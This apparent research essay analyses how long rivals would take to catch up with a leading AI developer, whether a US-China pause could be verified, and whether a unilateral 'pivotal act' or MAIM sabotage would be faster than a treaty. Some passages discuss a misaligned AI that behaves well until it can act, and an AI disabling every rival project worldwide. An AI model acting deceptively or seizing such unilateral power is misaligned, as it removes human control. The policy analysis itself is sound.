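On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes will include the United States and China. Britain would pursue it while chairing the G20 in 2027. Both countries belong to the G20, which gives the compact an advantage over the Paris Call. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. But the G20 works by consensus and its communiqués are not binding, so Trump could block the compact or accept it and then ignore it. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business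 Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting for a declaration could therefore delay a law.

### What the change of tone is worth

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked governments for tools to pace AI development. In mid-September, Trump was still calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. By early November, he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. By the end of that month, both he and Xi had talked about keeping AI under human control, and the British prime minister and the UN secretary-general had called for international agreement.

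A pessimist can point out that none of this required the two leading powers to give anything up. Governments produced declarations within weeks, while the EU put off the AI Act's high-risk duties by at least 16 months. The United States tightened its chip controls the same week Trump met Xi. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts warned the controls, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could all strain relations. On this reading, leaders have learned to talk about the danger but are still unwilling to make sacrifices, and the slowest stages have not begun.

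An optimist could argue that recognition has to come first and may be the hardest stage to speed up. *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (The News International, 2026) reports that some analysts thought the AI channel might be the most consequential result of the Washington summit. Modest channels have preceded larger agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in June 1963 and the Partial Test Ban less than seven weeks later. That precedent is weaker than it looks because they had already been discussing a test ban for eight years, and the United States and China have no comparable history of negotiating limits on AI.

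The optimist is probably right that recognition has advanced, but it is not clear that it has advanced enough to make drastic measures politically possible, which is when Guest's four years begin. If such measures became possible in September 2026, the Bristol AI Safety Centre's first guess of one to two years would have an agreement signed between September 2027 and September 2028. Guest's four years would have it signed in September 2030, the year in which someone would have built superintelligence in the AI Futures Project's scenario if governments had not agreed. If a president's opposition to "any form of robust regulation" means that drastic measures are not yet possible, the signing dates all move later.

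Five months is also too short to tell a lasting change from a reaction to the summer's AI incidents. Nobody outside the two governments knows whether either has used the incident channel, and neither has had to give up much to keep a promise on AI. In the INF talks, the useful sign was the Soviet Union's acceptance of inspections in principle, 21 months before inspectors started work. The equivalent for AI would be an American or Chinese offer to let the other's inspectors into its data centres, and neither has made one.

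## How long rivals take to catch up, before and after an agreement

Governments would need at least a year, and probably several, to turn their current concern about AI into a treaty with working inspections. Whether that is too slow depends on how far rivals are behind the leader now and how long they would take to catch up if the leader stopped.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

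According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by only four months on average since January 2026. When an open model catches up, everyone with enough chips gains the ability at once.

Lags in months are less exact than they look. The four-month lag of open models corresponds to 8 points on the index, but Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The frontier may have risen faster than that recently, but the lag also depends on how it is measured. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a follower's score usually falls between those of two frontier models, so the measured lag is too long if the follower is matched to the weaker model and too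 short if it is matched to the stronger one.

Comparisons of test scores make China look closer. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in May 2023. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, whose measure of the gap fell to 6 per cent in June 2026 from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. But converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast the scores are rising.

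The trend may also have reversed. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Most estimates of the lag are therefore between four and nine months. The next American company is usually less far behind, so if one company built dangerous AI today, a second might follow within a few months.

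### Two years and five actors

Nobody can directly test Yudkowsky's 2022 guess that five others would follow the leader within two years, because no developer is known to have built AI that could destroy the world. But Epoch AI's scores show how quickly less dangerous abilities have spread. The table shows how soon five companies released models that scored at least as high as OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and o1 (December 2024). Some may have reached those scores earlier with other models.

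| Company | Matched GPT-4 within | Matched o1 within |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 16 months | 6 months |
| Google DeepMind | 23 months | 4 months |
| DeepSeek | 23 months | 12 months |
| xAI | 24 months | 7 months |
| Alibaba | 26 months | 8 months |

All five matched GPT-4 in 26 months or less and o1 in a year or less. Yudkowsky's figure of two years was about right or slightly too short for GPT-4, and at least double the actual time for o1. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the dates could be wrong by a few months, but not by enough to support the idea that followers need many years.

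His number of actors has held up less clearly. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the very front, with dozens of strong Chinese ones behind them. If only the largest training runs can produce dangerous AI, three companies might have it for some time before a fourth does. Rapid diffusion among companies is a serious problem for a company that hopes to control AI alone. But the five companies in the table are subject mainly to two governments, so a treaty between the United States and China could cover all of them.

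These examples also come from a period when nobody was trying to stop the followers. A company that built dangerous AI might slow diffusion by keeping its methods secret and using the AI to extend its lead. But a rival might steal the model, which would end the lead at once.

### A deadline in 2027

The time left before the window opens may also be short. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts sharply forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

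Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November. Their simple extrapolations now place the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. When they adjusted their full model to match METR's estimate, its median forecast was February 2027.

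These dates are uncertain. METR's estimate concerns one company, and METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not firmly explain why their earlier model had been so wrong.

The group's forecasts have also changed a lot within a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes.

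If the November forecasts are right, the timetable in Plan A, which the group published only in July, will be too slow. Several of its authors now think AI has a substantial chance of surpassing top human experts before 2028, but the scenario places the agreement in 2029 and the planned pause in 2035.

Lifland and colleagues now recommend an industry-wide pause first, followed by an international agreement. If the relevant alarm began in September 2026, inspectors would be at work by October 2027 on the most optimistic estimates and in late 2030 on Guest's. A one-year pause starting in early 2027 would still be in force in October 2027 but would end long before late 2030.

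### What happens if the leader stops

A pause by American companies alone would last only until China caught up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms Americans discovered, and a halt would leave less to copy. The group concludes that slowing down at home could gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain years, perhaps decades.

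MIRI is less hopeful about a halt by the leader alone, because it expects the country in second place to catch up and then carry on as before. It doesn't think racing is any better. Scher says a plan for American companies to race ahead of China would give them "only a couple months" to make AI safe.

MIRI expects a pact among the United States, China and their allies to last much longer, because its members would control nearly all production of advanced chips. Countries outside the pact could hire its members' researchers, host secret projects and improve algorithms, but MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to overcome the members' advantage. This view is more optimistic about partial restraint than Yudkowsky's was in 2022, and it depends on China joining.

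All these estimates assume that followers cannot steal the leader's work. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. The real lead would then be close to zero, regardless of test scores. For this reason, the AI Futures Project suggests that slowing down while rapidly improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead.

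### Why a follower slows down

Gan expresses the follower's progress as an equation. In its simplest form,

progress per month = a + δG

where *a* is the follower's own research, *G* is the gap between it and the leader, and *δ* is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan calls this learning diffusion. It covers published ideas, copied methods and anything else that reaches the follower from the frontier.

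Suppose the follower is 100 units and six months behind the leader but keeping pace, so it advances by about 16.7 units a month. If four-fifths of that progress comes from learning what the leader has done (diffusion), then diffusion supplies 13.3 units a month and the follower's own research supplies 3.3. If the leader then halts, the follower has less left to learn as it catches up, so it slows down. When it has closed half the gap, diffusion supplies 6.7 units a month and total progress falls to 10. Just before it catches up, it advances by little more than 3.3 units a month. The first half of the gap takes less than four months to close, and the second half takes more than eight.

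The catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

With these numbers, *δ* is 0.133 and *δG/a* is 4, so the follower needs about 12 months, twice its original lag. If it learned nothing from the leader, it would keep its speed and catch up in six months.

Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, so the 12 months is not independent evidence for the group's estimate of a year. Gan then calculated how much of the follower's initial progress must come from learning from the leader for both figures to be true. The full model gives 81 per cent. The simple equation gives 94 per cent for a four-month lag and 58 per cent for an eight-month lag.

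This leaves Gan's follower able to do only as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of its compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in compute at ten to one. Gan assumes that research output grows with the square root of compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could do about 32 per cent as much research. Gan also simulates followers that do 27 and 42 per cent as much, which catch up in 9.1 and 7.6 months. A year may therefore overestimate how long China would take to catch up, although Chinese companies divide their chips among many projects.

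### Slowing down alone

The same equation can also model a leader slowing down while the follower keeps going at full speed. Gan adds a risk of catastrophe that rises with capability and falls with safety research. He assumes that one country developing AI at full speed would face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The results compare policies under that assumption and are not forecasts.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | Chance if both countries finish |
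|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader limits capability research to 5% of compute and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader may use only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Leader slows down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

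"Finishing" here means building AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The middle column applies if whichever country finishes first can then stop the other from causing a catastrophe. Gan suggests a "defensive intervention", which is close to a pivotal act. If the first country can't stop the other, even a two-year pause by both leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe, because the follower eventually finishes its less careful project. People who cite the large reductions in the middle column as a reason to slow down are therefore also relying on someone to stop the follower afterwards. The alternative is to make the follower more careful. If it did as much for safety as the leader normally does, the chance of catastrophe when both finish would be 62 per cent after a 12-month pause by the leader, instead of 94 per cent.

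Two of the policies increase the risk in the middle column, although both would make the leader's own project safer. They slow the leader mostly at the end, when AI is most capable, so the follower catches up just as both countries have dangerous systems. This result is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which proposed rules of both kinds in August. It considered a risk ceiling the best rule if governments could run it well, because it would slow development when AI is most dangerous and when researchers have the best AI to help them with safety.

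Much of the disagreement is about what the leader does when the follower gets close. In Gan's simulation, the leader follows a fixed rule throughout. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to relax its limits and speed up again if China is about to take the lead. Under its plan, the United States is therefore less vulnerable to being overtaken than Gan's simulation suggests, but only if the government notices in time and is willing to abandon its safety rules. Amodei proposes waiting up to 90 days before using a new model for research, which is a milder form of the rule about older models, for which the AI Futures Project suggests nine months.

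### Why an agreement has a clock

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but their growing stocks of chips let a cheating follower close it faster the longer the pause lasts. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. After two years, each country has 16 times as much, and a follower's own research is four times as fast under the square-root rule. Making *a* four times as large in the simple equation cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about five. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up while the follower is catching up, gives 5.74 months.

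The leader's response window shrinks in the same way. A leader that discovers cheating must restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it, so it has the follower's catch-up time minus any delay in restarting. A fixed time limit for detecting cheating therefore becomes too long as the pause continues. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret project would be quick enough at the start of the pause, but a project that began a year later would overtake the leader in 8.6 months.

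Gan then asks whether two self-interested governments would keep such an agreement, and gives each possible result a value. Each government gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. If one cheats while the other keeps waiting, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other government restarts and both get 1.

A government gets a payoff of 2.5 if it complies with the agreement. If it cheats, it gets 3.2 unless it is caught in time, in which case it gets 1. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 per cent. A shorter response window gives inspectors less time to detect cheating, so governments have to pay for more monitoring to keep the chance at that level.

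Each government's payoff is 1.5 higher from cooperation than from a race, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5.

| Months since the pause began | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to each government |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at 18.9 months into the pause, when the response window is 6.89 months. After that, each government would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter the other. The follower is still no closer to the leader than on the first day, so governments that watched only the gap between their models would miss the problem.

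Deterrence in this model also leaves a government that cheats anyway with a 68 per cent chance of success, because the chance of catching it in time is only 32 per cent. To reduce its chance of success to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, the governments would need more than three times as much monitoring as either would pay for. Someone who thinks a single secret project could kill everyone would not accept a 68 per cent chance that such a project succeeds, even if a rational government would expect to lose by cheating.

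### What moves the date

The date of 18.9 months changes a great deal with Gan's inputs:

| Change from the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
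| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower does 27% as much research as the leader | 8.0 |
| The follower does 42% as much research as the leader | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | never possible |

Equal safety research makes cooperation safer, so both governments have more to lose by cheating and are willing to pay more for monitoring. A response window of 5.44 months is then enough, or 3.45 months if monitoring costs half as much. In the half-cost case, the limit of 31.8 months comes from the length of the pause, which Gan sets at 36 months. Beyond that limit, the pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up.

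A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in only 4.4 months, because it relies on its own research, which does not slow down as the gap closes. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either government would pay for. An agreement could still begin if monitoring cost half as much, so cheap verification is most valuable between near equals. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute falls between the table's rows for 27 and 42 per cent. Using Astral Codex Ten's figure, an agreement between the United States and China might therefore hold for only three to eight months at Gan's assumed cost of monitoring.

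Gan chose illustrative values for the cost of monitoring and for how much governments value each result. Gan also assumed a rate of compute growth and a fixed 12-month window for the follower to respond if the leader cheats. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation could end after 12.4 months. Doubling the length of full-speed development from 18 to 36 months moves the point at which cooperation could end only from 18.9 to 19.1 months.

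It is more questionable to treat being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, as Gan does. In the main example, a leader that waits until the pause ends is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, because its research is so much stronger. The follower in this example therefore has a reason to cheat only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a government could use it to attack.

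In Gan's agreement game, a more dangerous race can make cooperation harder to sustain. The game assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. With the much higher risks from the simulations, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in disaster. Its threat to restart would not be believable, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause eventually makes a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable, but cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. People who expect misaligned AI to kill everyone therefore cannot rely on the threat of a renewed race to hold an agreement together, and need a different penalty, such as the sanctions and attacks on data centres in MIRI's draft.

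Gan varies the relative strength of the two countries, and in every case that leaves any response window at the start, the window is shorter after 24 months. An agreement that lets compute grow therefore has to improve its monitoring over time or end before the window becomes too short. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, beyond the last date in the table. The AI Futures Project also worries that unused compute would be "dry tinder" for very fast progress once an agreement ended.

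The follower's catch-up time falls as chips accumulate, so an agreement that also stopped both countries from adding compute would remove this cause. Gan's model therefore supports halting chip production even if governments can track every new chip, because declared chips in a monitored data centre also shorten the response window if a government might seize them. Secret improvements in algorithms could still shorten that window, and they are much harder to stop than chip production.

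## Whether unilateral action would be faster

If one company built dangerous AI today, a second could follow within a few months, which is too little time to set up a treaty with working inspections. A company acting alone would have the same few months, and it could not begin the hardest part of the work until its AI existed. This weakens the argument, often made by people who favour a pivotal act, that the short gap means someone has to act alone.

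### What a pivotal act requires

The term "pivotal act" originally covered more than stopping rivals. The entry *Pivotal act* on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained AI alignment, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not count, because neither would make advanced AI safer.

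Most of the pivotal acts that people discuss would stop every other AI project. To carry one out, a company would need:

1. an AI strong enough to do it
2. good reason to trust that AI
3. an effect that lasts after rivals start to rebuild
4. a way to survive the response of governments

An AI may become dangerous before it is strong enough for a pivotal act, since doing great harm takes less ability than finding and disabling AI projects worldwide. The company might therefore have to keep improving its AI after the window opens, while others catch up. AI that does AI research could speed up this improvement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that if such AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Physical work would take longer, because an AI that invented new machines would still need factories to make them.

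Checking whether the AI is safe to use would probably be the slowest step in unilateral action. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that people could solve alignment with 100 years and unlimited retries, but that they will have to succeed on "the first critical try". A company can test weaker models, or test the strong one in simulation, but it cannot rehearse disabling the world's AI projects. A misaligned AI that understood its situation might also behave well until it had a real chance to act.

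Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work, and Yudkowsky thinks researchers may need at least 30, but five companies matched OpenAI's o1 within a year. The company acting alone faces an inequality much like the one for governance:

B + C + A < W

where *B* is the time it needs to make its AI strong enough, *C* the time to check it, *A* the time to act, and *W* the window. If these took three months, a year and three months, the company would finish in 18 months. That would fit into a two-year window but not into a one-year window. Governments can also do more of their work in advance. They can draft a treaty or register chips before anyone has built dangerous AI, whereas a company can prepare its tests early but cannot run them on a system that doesn't exist yet.

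A narrower AI might be quicker to check. According to Arbital, the central problem for such proposals is finding a pivotal act that could be done by an AI that can do little else and is therefore much safer to build. Nobody has found one. Most acts that would make enough difference seem to need general reasoning, and an AI too limited to perform them would not help, even if it were perfectly safe.

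The act's effects would also have to last. If a company destroyed the world's AI chips but left the factories standing, the factories could replace a large share within a year. If it destroyed the factories as well, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people could keep improving the algorithms in the meantime. If alignment takes 30 years, the company would have to keep watching everyone for decades, which is closer to governing the world than to a single act.

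One of Arbital's examples would avoid much of this. An AI would make digital copies of fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people, so they could do 30 years of thinking in just over a day. The company would hardly need to hold its rivals back. But it would first need an AI that could invent the technology to copy human brains, and that AI would be about as hard to trust as one that could disable every rival. Even then, the copied researchers might fail.

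A company that disabled computers in other countries would be attacking those countries. In the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, one reader objected that every government would then treat the team as an enemy and destroy it. The company's own government could also arrest the staff and seize the AI. To prevent this, the company would need either the backing of a powerful state, which takes time to win, or an AI able to hold off armies, which would be even harder to trust. Another commenter said that the less political ability a group has, the more technical ability it needs, and vice versa.

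### Deterrence by sabotage

A state does not need superhuman AI to stop a rival, because it already has spies, hackers and missiles. It can skip the two requirements that would take a company longest. Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, based a strategy on this idea with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, now Meta's AI chief.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state trying to build superintelligence alone endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it loses control of the system, everyone may die, and if it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this has less reason to start. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could still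 destroy the other in return. Unlike a successful pivotal act, which would leave one actor in charge, MAIM would hold back all the major powers.

Sabotage would start with spying and covert interference. If these failed, a state could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities. Each step would give the target a chance to back down. A project would be hard to protect because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

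Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM can work "without lengthy treaty negotiations", because states only have to recognise the situation they are in. If so, unilateral action would avoid the time that governance needs for negotiation and entry into force, leaving only the time needed to recognise the situation and detect a dangerous project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that intelligence agencies and military hackers already routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks. A state alarmed enough could probably begin sabotage within weeks or months.

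However, the strategy is only meant to gain some years in which governments would develop better ways to check on one another. It is a more dangerous way to gain time than export controls, and governments would still have to use that time to reach an agreement.

### Detection, thresholds and escalation

A state can't sabotage a project until it knows about it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss an important new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model, for instance, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government might also attack chips meant for a national cloud service, believing they were for a superintelligence project. Because each side knows the other could strike on weak evidence, each has a reason to strike first.

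Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. They cite projections that fully automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice. They also expect states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls the inspection argument circular, because a state would have to threaten a response to something it could not yet see to gain the right to see it. The state could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but that would bring it closer to war. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the race is dangerous, but this doesn't make a mistaken attack any less likely under MAIM.

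Critics also object that MAIM has no clear threshold for an attack. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at a state setting thousands of AIs to do AI research without people, but MIRI thinks this is too late to leave any margin for error. A state could also approach the line gradually, without ever taking a step large enough to justify an attack. Anthropic's recent experience supports this objection. AI has already sped up the company's research considerably, but there was no single day on which a rival government could have said that the company had gone too far.

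Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Minor sabotage could also show a rival what will not be tolerated. But the comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it seems, because everyone would notice a national power cut at once, whereas a company can automate its research gradually and in private.

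The most serious objection to sabotage is that it may be too weak to stop a project and still provoke a war. A developer can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. MIRI reports that in two series of war games, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. If a state thinks superintelligence would let it dominate the world, the threat of a delay will not deter it, so its rivals would have to threaten much wider attacks.

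Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, add that the threat gives a state little reason to stop its project, because it loses about as much by giving the project up as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if the project continues, because the state would have to spend money on defences and would reveal how determined it was.

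In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the researcher Oscar Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would set American AI back by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war.

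Guest's figures for treaties imply only a 2 per cent chance of a signed agreement within two years of the alarm. Sabotage is therefore much more likely to achieve something quickly. However, it might gain only six months, while a treaty that worked could gain decades.

Other researchers at RAND would avoid threats of sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become better at withstanding whatever its rivals build, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

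### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone who could act alone meant well, harmful action would be too likely. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who can each do something that affects everyone. Each judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. If it would in fact do harm, one actor's mistake is enough to make it happen. When each of *N* actors has an independent chance *p* of making that mistake, the chance that at least one acts is

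1 − (1 − p)^N

With a 10 per cent chance for each actor, the result rises quickly:

| Number of actors able to act | Chance that at least one wrongly acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

Diffusion therefore makes both a misaligned AI and a mistaken pivotal act more likely. The calculation assumes that actors make mistakes independently, but AI companies read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they may tend to make the same mistakes. If they always made the same judgment, the chance of a mistaken pivotal act would stay at 10 per cent no matter how many actors there were.

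The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might produce an enormous explosion. He planned to tell nobody. But when war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. A company considering a pivotal act could easily overestimate its rivals in the same way.

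Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors should share their evidence, hold a vote or defer to an existing institution. An actor that cannot consult the others should act only if it expects a larger benefit than it would otherwise require. In their model, each of four potential actors should act only if the benefit it expects is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. Consultation can be quick. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists paused research that combined DNA from different organisms, and by February 1975 they had broadly agreed on safety guidelines. But the microbiologists were not in a military race, and AI companies and governments may be less willing to wait for one another.

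The same arithmetic applies to treaties, because a single government can sometimes block a good one. If each government had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, a treaty that needed only the United States and China would fail 19 per cent of the time. A treaty that needed five governments would fail 41 per cent of the time, and one that needed 44, as the Comprehensive Test Ban does, would fail 99 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to begin an AI treaty with as few essential members as possible.

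Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who defied the majority may have done more good than harm in the past. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend acting alone, but Bostrom and colleagues suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. The historical record is also a poor guide because a society can usually recover from a harmful leak, but it might not survive a pivotal act by a misaligned AI.

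### Comparing the odds

Defenders of pivotal acts can accept all these difficulties and still prefer to act alone. One commenter on Critch's essay called acting alone "a far easier problem" than getting the world to cooperate, even after considering the drawbacks Critch describes. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch says that a process shared among many actors would be safer because of how AI companies and armies would react to one company planning to act alone, but he does not claim that cooperation will succeed.

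The commenter has a point, since a 5 per cent chance of survival is better than a 1 per cent chance. But people also have to compare what happens if each plan fails. Let *s* be the chance that a plan succeeds and *r* the chance that humanity survives anyway if it does not. The total chance of survival is

s + (1 − s)r

If a company has a 60 per cent chance of meeting each of the four requirements for a pivotal act, provided it has met the ones before, its chance of meeting all four is about 13 per cent. Suppose that a treaty has a 10 per cent chance of success, which is the chance of a signature within three years of the alarm on Guest's figures. If humanity is certain to die when either plan fails, the pivotal act is slightly better. But a failed pivotal act could release a misaligned AI or start a war, while failed negotiations would leave people free to try something else. If the chance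 of surviving a failure is 5 per cent for the pivotal act and 20 per cent for the treaty, the treaty is clearly better, with a total chance of survival of 28 per cent against 17 per cent for the pivotal act.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about *r*. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's premises thinks *r* is close to zero whatever people try, and so cares mainly about which plan is more likely to succeed. People who think humanity has a fair chance without a pivotal act have much more to lose from a reckless one. The plans can also affect each other, because governments that feared an attack by an AI company might negotiate differently.

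Delaney suggests judging sabotage between states by weighing how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would improve the chance of solving alignment, and how a future shared with China compares with one the United States dominates. Forcing a rival to slow down may be worth some risk of nuclear war if alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause, but it would bring little benefit if alignment is fairly easy.

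### Force within an agreement

Governments can also combine a treaty with force. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal and MIRI's draft both allow attacks on dangerous AI projects, but under rules that many states have accepted. MIRI would draw the line much earlier than MAIM does, for example at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Other governments can see these activities more easily than progress in AI research. Clear limits and inspections would make a mistaken attack less likely. If several governments had to approve an attack, one government's error would not be enough to cause it.

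Hendrycks and Khoja, on the other side of the debate, take nearly the same position. They say that a more stable form of MAIM would include verification and enforcement, and that governments will not hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason. The threat of sabotage could be that reason, and it could begin long before a treaty took effect.

Actual sabotage during the negotiations would be riskier. One spy flight helped derail the 1960 test-ban talks, and an attack on a data centre would be a much greater provocation.

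## Whether belief in a short window makes it shorter

Companies and governments have to guess how long the window will be, and acting on that guess can change its length. A government that expects its rivals to build dangerous AI before any treaty could stop them may decide that its best hope is to build it first. It then spends more on AI and puts less effort into negotiating. Its rivals notice, conclude that it does not want an agreement, and speed up too.

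This feedback could make a false belief come true. Suppose that alarmed governments need three years to get an agreement working, and that several actors will be able to build dangerous AI in four years at the current pace. Anyone who calls an agreement hopeless is wrong. But if developers everywhere respond to the pessimism by working 50 per cent faster, they finish four years' work in two years and eight months, and the agreement comes four months too late. The pessimists will seem to have been right, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the pessimists had been more hopeful.

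### Two states and a 60 per cent threshold

A simple game shows how much can depend on what rivals believe about each other. Two states each decide whether to wait or race to build superintelligence. The numbers below are invented and give the value of each outcome to the state making the choice.

| | The other state waits | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 8 | 3 |

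Each state does best if both wait. Racing while the other waits is slightly worse, because the winner might lose control of its AI. A state that waits while the other races ends up at its rival's mercy.

Let *p* be the chance that the other state waits. Waiting is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth

8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p

Waiting is better if 10*p* is more than 3 + 5*p*, which means that *p* has to be above 60 per cent.

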